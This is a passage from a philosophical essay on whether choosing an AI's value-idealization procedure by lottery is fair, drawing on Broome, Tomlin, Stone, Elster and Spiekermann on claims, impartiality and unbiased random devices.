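The designers of an AI could use a similar partial lottery, leaving out E, which is far below the cutoff, and drawing among A, B and C. But a lottery can reduce the number of people whom everyone rejects only if there are several decisions. In the original example, without E, we can compare always using A with holding a new draw among people before each decision.

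| Number of decisions | Never get their procedure if the AI always uses A | Never get their procedure on average with a new draw each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 54% |
| 2 | 40% | 32% |
| 3 | 40% | 21% |
| 10 | 40% | 4% |

A group with share s of the people loses all m draws with probability (1 − s)^m, and the last column averages this probability over all 100 people. A lottery leaves more people with nothing than a vote does when there is one decision, but fewer from the second decision on.

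Later draws have value only if earlier results leave them open. If the first procedure drawn leads to the valley being flooded or lets the AI abolish the lottery, the losers have no remaining chances. Jain and colleagues describe a less dramatic problem they call patterned inequality, in which winning once makes a person more likely to win again. An AI that uses A for ten years might get people used to reflecting alone, so more of them favor A at the next draw.

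Lazenby thinks that when lotteries are repeated, the fact that someone has already had a chance and lost can be a reason to give the next chance to somebody else. On this view, C's supporters would have less to complain about after losing a draw than if they had never had a chance. That might be a comfort when the good is a kidney and another will arrive next month, but it would matter much less if one draw settled everything permanently.

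Jain and colleagues think randomness is sometimes unfair, as it would be for verdicts, because a court should decide whether each defendant is guilty and not compare defendants with one another. The valley residents' claim to keep their homes is similar because it does not depend on the strength of anyone else's claim to a favored procedure.

The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies the argument for randomness to AI alignment. It argues that Broome's theory is especially compelling for AI because systems operate on a large scale, share data and often resemble one another. Fairness would therefore require some randomness in the AI's own decisions. The published abstract does not name the speaker, who was probably the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. She has defended lotteries on the same grounds and was a listed speaker at AIH Lab's *The Philosophy of AI* (2025), a workshop on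 Gabriel's work that the lab behind the abstract helped organize.

In *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, Vredenburgh (2025) criticizes using fixed cutoffs to turn predictions into decisions. She argues that lotteries can be fairer even when claims are not exactly tied, particularly when the criteria are arbitrary and highly standardized. She also defends lotteries against the objection, which Fumagalli shares, that other arbitrary ways of choosing are just as good.

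A value-idealization procedure could easily be both arbitrary and standardized, since the designers might have no decisive reason to prefer A to B, and the AI would apply whichever one they chose to everyone. Choosing the procedure by a single lottery would leave it just as standardized. If the lottery selected A, the AI would use A for all 100 people in every decision, as it would if the designers had picked A themselves. To follow Vredenburgh's reasoning, the designers would have to randomize particular decisions instead, perhaps by holding a lottery only when A, B and C disagree. The AI might then build a school that all three procedures recommend and use a lottery to decide about the dam.

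## What "fair" means if no one has a claim

Suppose the 100 people have no claims that bear on the choice of procedure. The designers owe nobody the use of B, the arguments for an equal say fail, and none of the three procedures would flood anyone's home. The designers roll a die to choose among A, B and C with equal chances, and announce that the choice was fair. People often call coin tosses fair without asking who had a claim, so the designers may not mean by "fair" what Broome means.

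### Whether Broome's principle applies

For any two claimants x and y, Broome's principle requires that

(satisfaction of x's claim) / (strength of x's claim) = (satisfaction of y's claim) / (strength of y's claim).

If there are no claimants, no pair of them can break this condition, so it holds automatically, just as a woman without children never favors one of her children over another. On this reading, the designers have been perfectly fair. But they would have been just as fair if they had used A because a cousin invented it, or sold the choice to the highest bidder, so the principle doesn't support rolling a die.

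The other reading is that the principle does not apply. Piller describes the domain of Broome's theory as the treatment of people's claims, so the theory does not cover cases where there are none. Sharadin's version of the theory also fits this reading. It gives x a chance of S(x)/T, where S(x) is the strength of x's claim and T is the total strength of everyone's claims. If nobody has a claim, S(x) and T are both 0, and 0/0 is undefined, so the formula does not assign people equal chances or chances of any other size.

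This reading seems more natural, since nobody would praise the childless woman for her evenhandedness. On the first reading, the designers can truthfully say they were perfectly fair, and anyone who accuses them of unfairness is wrong. On the second, it makes no sense to call them either fair or unfair.

On either reading, the draw loses the advantage that a coin toss had in the case of Ruth and Sam. Suppose A is worth 10.1 to the group and B and C are each worth 10. The equal draw is then worth about 10.03 on average, 0.07 less than using A. If the 100 people had equal claims, the designers might reasonably accept that loss to treat them more equally, but without claims, Broome's theory gives the designers no reason to accept it.

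### A ticket, a pear and two textbooks

We make many choices where no one has a claim, and we do not talk about them all in the same way.

A teacher needs a textbook for her class and finds two that are equally good. She can't be unfair to the books, and the pupils will do equally well with either. If she tosses a coin to choose, calling the toss fair can only mean that the coin was unbiased.

*On Fair Lotteries* (Stone 2008) begins with a case that looks similar. James Watson and Francis Crick tossed a coin to decide whose name would come first on the DNA paper they submitted to *Nature*. But both had done the work, and each arguably had as good a claim to first place as the other, so this toss could be fair in Broome's sense.

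Mei has a spare concert ticket, and her friends Omar and Petra would both like it. She hasn't promised it to either of them. If she gives it to Omar because she enjoys his company, Petra may be disappointed but has little to complain about. Tossing a coin to spare Petra's feelings would be considerate, but Mei doesn't have to do it.

Now suppose Mei announces a coin toss, assigns heads to Omar, and then uses a coin with two heads. Petra has a good complaint, because Mei deceived her. By announcing the toss, Mei took on a duty to Petra to toss fairly. Likewise, if the AI's designers tell people that they will hold a draw, they owe it to those people to run it as described. But their claim comes from the announcement, so it can't be the reason for holding a draw.

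Finally, two hikers reach a wild tree at the same moment and find one ripe pear. Nobody owns it, and neither hiker is in charge of distributing it. Tossing a coin for the pear seems fair, and fighting over it does not. This is harder to explain for someone who thinks that fairness requires claims. They could say that each hiker has an equal claim to whatever belongs to no one, but then the hikers are claimants after all. Or they could say that "fair" here only means that neither hiker has any reason to accept worse odds than the other, so they would probably agree on even odds.

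The power of a very strong AI may be a little like the pear, since it is hard to see who could already have a claim to shape everyone's future. But the designers, unlike the hikers, control this power, so we also need to know how people should distribute things that they control but owe to no one.

### Tomlin's criticism of Broome

Tomlin (2012), in *On Fairness and Claims*, argues that Broome's theory cannot answer this question. If fairness is the proportional satisfaction of claims, Tomlin says, then:

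1. Fairness cannot help to determine who should have which claims.
2. We cannot use fairness to evaluate how claims are distributed.
3. Fairness cannot guide us in distributing claims, or goods that we do not owe to anyone.
4. No one can have a claim to be treated fairly.
5. Unfair treatment does not wrong anyone.

Tomlin thinks these consequences make it questionable that fairness concerns claims in the way Broome suggests.

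The first three depend on the order of explanation. On Broome's theory, people have claims first, and fairness then concerns how well others satisfy them. Suppose a town sets up a holiday fund, and no one has a claim on it until the council adopts rules about which residents may draw on it. If the council leaves out one street because the mayor dislikes the people there, most of us would call the rules unfair. But Broome's principle covers only how the council treats claims once they exist. Tomlin allows that we may sometimes work out what claims people have from what seems fair, but his point is that the fairness cannot be what gives them those claims.

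Broome could reply that claims are moral, not just legal. If the street's residents need holidays as much as everyone else, perhaps they had a claim before the rules existed. This reply works for some cases, but it requires the claim to come from need or some other source besides fairness. It also doesn't cover gifts that nobody needs.

Tomlin's example is a divorced father who takes one of his daughters to the zoo but not her younger sister. Even if he owed neither girl a trip, it seems unfair to take only one of them. Yet it does not seem wrong at all that he doesn't take the girl next door. A theory of fairness should explain the difference.

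In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome considers, but is very skeptical of, the idea that everyone has an equal claim to good, meaning whatever makes their life go well. If everyone did, the younger daughter and the girl next door would have the same claim, so it wouldn't explain why they are in different positions. Tomlin adds that equal claims don't necessarily come from the value of equality, and the example would require claims that do.

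He describes two better explanations. The younger daughter might have a claim, based on equality, to get what her sister gets. The girl next door has no such claim on the father, so he does not treat her unfairly. Alternatively, the younger daughter might have a claim to fair treatment. The father would then treat both girls unfairly by leaving them at home, but he would wrong only his daughter. The first explanation seems more plausible, because hardly anyone would say that the father was unfair to the girl next door. Either way, the daughter has a claim based on fairness or equality, and Broome's theory does not allow for such claims.

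The fourth consequence follows for a similar reason. Suppose Ruth and Sam each had a claim to fair treatment as well as a claim to the drug. By Broome's principle, fairness would require the hospital to satisfy these extra claims equally too. But the hospital could do that by denying both patients fair treatment, so being equally unfair to both would count as fair, at least as far as the extra claims are concerned.

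The fifth consequence is surprising because Broome calls unfairness "plainly an individual harm". His reason is that a claim is a duty owed to a particular person, so that person suffers when others satisfy it less than in proportion to its strength. But Romeo's debts show a gap in this reasoning. If he pays Abram and Benvolio 20 each, Benvolio is 40 short of what he is owed, and the division is unfair. If he pays them 5 and 15, Benvolio is 45 short, yet Broome considers the division perfectly fair. So Benvolio's shortfall can't be what makes the first division unfair to him. For it to be unfair to him, he would also need a claim to do no worse, in proportion, than Abram.

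Other critics of Broome have tried to improve his notion of claims without giving it up. Heilmann and Wintein (2017), in *How to be fairer*, suggest that this notion is too restrictive and that game theory can help correct it. Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, finds several problems in Broome's theory but still defends the idea that fairness requires satisfying claims proportionally.

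Tomlin's argument seems to count against Broome's theory as an account of everything we call fair. It would be odd to tell the younger daughter that "unfair" is the wrong word, though a defender of Broome could say that the father is unkind, or that he fails in his duty to give his daughters equal attention, and that neither is a failure of fairness.

It is less clear that the argument helps the AI's designers. If the zoo trip was unfair, that is because the father has a relationship to his daughter that he does not have to the girl next door. If the designers have a similar relationship to the 100 people because the AI will act on those people's behalf, the 100 may have claims to equal treatment, in which case we were wrong to suppose that nobody had a claim. If there is no such relationship, the 100 are like the girl next door, and the father would not have been fairer to her by drawing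 lots between her and his daughter. So the argument gives us reason to recognize more claimants than Broome does, but little reason to call a draw fair when nobody has a claim.

The exception would be a case where leaving someone out is unfair even though the distributor has no special relationship to them. If the father took every child on the street except the girl next door, many people would call that unfair. Perhaps he would be humiliating her, which is wrong whether or not he owes anyone a trip.

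### An unbiased device

"Fair" can also describe a coin or a die. In his 1987 lectures *Taming Chance*, Elster says that people usually want lotteries to be fair, by which he means that the device is random and unbiased. A coin that lands heads about half the time is fair in this sense even if no one benefits from the toss.

A lottery can be unfair in this sense even if the officials who run it favor nobody. In the American draft lottery of 1940, the serial numbers ran from 1 to 9,000, but no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. By Elster's figures, chance would produce this less than once in 15 × 10⁴⁰ lotteries. Poor mixing caused a similar problem in 1970.

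An unbiased device can give people unequal odds. In Georgia's land lottery of 1832, each citizen had one chance, but orphans, veterans of the Revolutionary War and heads of families had two. Using an unbiased device also does not make a decision good, since a judge could flip a fair coin to decide whether to jail an innocent man.

Elster describes a class where 10 of 20 pupils will receive some good. The teacher lists them alphabetically and matches the list with a sequence of ten 0s and ten 1s. The pupils might suspect favoritism if the teacher chose the sequence from many that were equally patternless. But they could accept even a sequence that alternated between 0 and 1 if a machine produced it and they had checked that the machine was unbiased. Elster concludes that it matters for fairness that people think the device is unbiased.

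He adds that it can be enough for the outcomes to be equally likely as far as anyone knows. Thomas Gataker, who wrote a book on lots in 1619, imagined two travelers who disagree about which way to go and agree to follow the next bird that flies past. The bird does not fly at random, but neither traveler can predict or control it. Such a method works badly if one of them can. Darius and his competitors agreed to give the Persian empire to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place. Darius had his horse meet a mare there beforehand so that it would neigh when it returned.

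Elster's remedy is for one person to name an event that has already happened but whose outcome nobody knows, and for another to decide which outcome goes with which option. No one can then influence the event, and the person who named it cannot benefit from guessing its outcome. The AI's designers would need something like this, because in any lottery somebody has to decide what each outcome means, for example that a 1 or 2 means A. If that person already knew how the die had landed, the draw would be worthless however good the die was.

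### Stone's theory of lotteries

An unbiased device is useful mainly because it limits the person who uses it. Stone explains the value of lotteries this way in several papers and a book.

Sometimes our reasons do not single out one option. Stone says in *The Concept of Picking* that an agent must then fall back on some process unrelated to reasons, and so "picks" rather than "chooses". The teacher picks if she just takes the textbook on the left. Stone thinks that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification but are equally desirable in the right circumstances. *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone 2014) lists four ways to decide without reasons: picking, randomizing, deferring and judging. The teacher randomizes if she tosses a coin, and defers if she lets a colleague decide.

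If picking is legitimate, we need some further reason to use a lottery. Stone argues that a person free to pick may act on a bad reason, perhaps without noticing. A lottery prevents this because it does not use reasons at all, which he calls its sanitizing effect. In *Three Arguments for Lotteries* (Stone 2010), he argues that the usual arguments for lotteries all depend on this effect. These are that our reasons do not settle the matter, that a lottery is fair, and that it removes bad incentives. For example, if everyone knows that a die will decide who gets a contract, nobody gains by flattering the official in charge.

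A lottery keeps good reasons out of a decision as well as bad ones. According to a review of his 2011 book *The Luck of the Draw* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Stone thinks a lottery is appropriate when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones.

We can give this rule some numbers. Suppose A, B and C are worth 12, 10 and 8 to the group, in an order that the designers do not know for certain. An equal draw is worth 10 on average. If the designers choose for good reasons, they will sometimes make mistakes, and the result is worth 11 on average. If they choose for bad reasons, such as a friend's profit, it is worth 8. Let h be the probability that they act on good reasons. Choosing directly is then worth

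11h + 8(1 − h) = 8 + 3h.

This is less than 10 if h is below 2/3, so they should hold a lottery if there is more than a one-in-three chance that they would choose for bad reasons. Otherwise, they should use their judgment.

This argument works even if nobody has a claim. Suppose one of two publishers offers the teacher a free holiday if she adopts its book. Neither publisher has a claim to her choice, and if the books are equally good, the pupils lose nothing either way. Tossing a coin still prevents the holiday from deciding which book she picks.

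But Stone also has a theory of when lotteries are just, which does need claimants. In *Lotteries, Justice and Probability* (Stone 2009), he begins from the intuition that a fair lottery is the right way to allocate a scarce good among people with equally strong claims. He sets out three conditions for a conception of justice that fits this intuition: efficient outcomes, fair outcomes and fair treatment. Unlike the other two, fair treatment appears only in the allocator's intentions, not in the final allocation. In the book, the conditions are that like cases get like treatment, that we help someone whenever this leaves nobody else worse off, and that stronger claims get priority, a condition that can apply only if people have claims.

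Claims also make it easier to explain why a reason is bad. If two patients have equal claims to a drug, any reason to favor one of them that has nothing to do with their claims is suspect. Without claims, whether a reason is bad depends on the chooser's role. Mei enjoys Omar's company, and that is a good reason to give him the ticket. Victor owns land that B would make valuable, but a designer's enjoyment of his company would be a bad reason to choose B. The designers have power over the AI for a purpose, and enjoying Victor's company has nothing to do with that purpose.

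The review also objects that Stone seems to combine two requirements: that the allocator not act on a reason for favoring one of the strongest claimants, and that each of them have the same probability of winning. The philosopher Matt Cavanagh has argued that one can be met without the other and that preventing partiality is the one that matters.

In the designers' case too, a lottery can be impartial without giving equal chances, or give equal chances without being impartial. If the die has a hidden flaw and lands on 1 or 2 half the time, A has a better chance than B, though no one is favoring A. On the other hand, a designer who secretly prefers C might recommend an equal draw because C, with only ten supporters out of 100, would lose a vote. Every procedure would have the same chance, but the designer would have been partial in choosing a lottery. So a lottery only keeps bad reasons out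 of the decisions that people leave to it, not out of the earlier decisions about whether to hold one, which procedures to include and what odds to give them.

### What losers can accept

A lottery might also count as fair because it gives the losers a reason to accept the result. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that equal chances beforehand are not enough for this. The allocator should also be able to tell losers truthfully that the result could easily have been different and that they could have won.

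Imagine that two 50-year-olds have equal claims to something only one of them can have. Decades ago, a lottery gave each of them a number that determined where they went to university. They have forgotten the numbers, so their chances are equal as far as anyone knows. The allocator looks up the numbers and favors the person with the lower one. Spiekermann thinks the loser has a complaint. With a lower number she would have studied in another city, made other friends and become quite a different person, so it is not very convincing to tell her that she, as she is now, could easily have won. A coin toss is better because it could have landed differently without her past being any different.

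A lottery based on the two people's conception dates would be even worse. If the loser's parents had conceived a child on a different date, it would almost certainly have been a different child, so the loser could not have won. If the result depended on only one of the dates, the allocator could give one person a better reason than the other, which Spiekermann considers unfair.

These examples are a problem for Elster's advice to use events that have already happened. Past events are hard to manipulate, but some of them have shaped the people involved. The designers would need either a past event that made no difference to anyone's life or a public die roll.

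According to Spiekermann, the statement matters because it respects the loser as the person she is and because it means that her hope of winning was not an illusion.

The die roll meets this standard for Nadia, who favors B because of her religious community, since B could easily have come up. A vote doesn't meet it. Walden argued that if we don't know who is on which side, everyone has the same chance of being in the majority. But Nadia would probably have needed a different upbringing to be among A's 60 supporters.

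Spiekermann is discussing people with claims, and it is not obvious that the argument applies to people without them. The burglar who rolls a die to decide whether to break in could truthfully tell the householder that the roll might easily have gone the other way, but the householder would still have no reason to accept the burglary. That statement gives someone a reason to accept the outcome only if someone had to go without and the person holding the lottery was entitled to leave the decision to chance.

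When no one has a claim, it is also hard to say who the losers are. If they are everyone who would have preferred another result, they include people who wanted procedure D, which the designers left off the list. The designers cannot truthfully tell these people that D could easily have won. To truthfully tell every loser that their preferred procedure could easily have won, the designers would have to list every procedure anyone wants, including E, which guesses people's values from their social media posts.

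If the designers owe the losers a reason, the losers have a claim to a justification, though not to the procedure they favored, and we are no longer supposing that no one has any claims. If the designers don't owe them a reason, explaining how the draw worked would still be good, because it would help disappointed people live with the result. But anyone who never hears the explanation has no complaint of unfairness.

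### Whether a biased chooser wrongs anyone

The designers might say they used a lottery because a biased choice would have wronged people. This seems to defend the draw without supposing that anyone had a claim to a procedure. But not every kind of bias wrongs someone.

Mei is biased in favor of Omar, but she wrongs no one. If the teacher took the holiday, she would mainly wrong her school, which trusted her to choose on the merits. The other publisher would have its own complaint if the school had invited it to compete and promised to consider the books impartially. Similarly, if the designers sell the choice to Victor, they betray whoever gave them their position. This could include the 100 people, who would then have a claim that the designers do their job honestly.

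Contempt is different because it can wrong people even when the wrongdoer has no special role. Suppose a baker gives away unsold bread every evening, though he doesn't owe it to anybody. If he refuses to give any to one family because he despises their religion, he wrongs them. If the designers reject B because they despise Nadia's community, they likewise wrong her, even though they never owed her the use of B.

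So people do have claims against a biased chooser in these cases, but the claims are to honesty or basic respect, and the designers could satisfy either without a lottery. They could use A because it comes first in the alphabet, as long as they had not chosen the names to get that result. They could also study the procedures carefully and use the one they honestly think is best. If they do not trust themselves to be honest, a lottery is a sensible precaution, but the 100 people still have no claim to a one-in-three chance of anything.

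On Broome's theory, these claims can count as moral duties outside fairness. Someone who shares Tomlin's doubts might say that contempt for Nadia is clearly unfair and that a theory of fairness should cover it. Even if that is right, the designers would avoid the unfairness by not acting on contempt, so it would not follow that using A without a draw was unfair to her.

### Choosing a word for the draw

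Even if no one has a claim of any of these kinds, whether the designers' draw was unbiased depends on the die and on how they matched numbers to procedures. Other people could check both, for instance by rolling the die a few thousand times and asking when the designers did the matching.

Whether the draw was impartial depends on the designers. If one of them had a stake in Victor's land, rolling the die kept that interest from influencing the choice among A, B and C. But the draw would not be impartial if the same designer had left a procedure off the list because it was bad for Victor. People would therefore also need to know about the decisions made before the draw, and the motives behind those are harder to check than a die.

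If none of the designers had anything to gain and they had run out of reasons to prefer one option, the draw was merely convenient. Elster imagines a walker who tosses a coin where a road divides in the forest. The walker has nobody to be partial toward. The coin saves time, but going left without tossing it would do just as well. The designers could say the same about rolling a die for A, B and C, though a choice with such large effects deserves more thought about whether the reasons have run out.

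The draw was either not fair in Broome's sense or fair only in an empty sense, in which selling the choice to Victor would also have been fair. The designers could still say that they used a fair die. But if they say that the choice of procedure was fair, Nadia will probably think they mean that they gave her something they owed her, and we are supposing that they owed her nothing. Elster thinks people are reluctant to admit that reasons cannot settle a choice and prefer "the rituals of reason". It would be more honest for the designers to tell her that they could not find a good reason to prefer one procedure and rolled a die so that their own interests would not decide.
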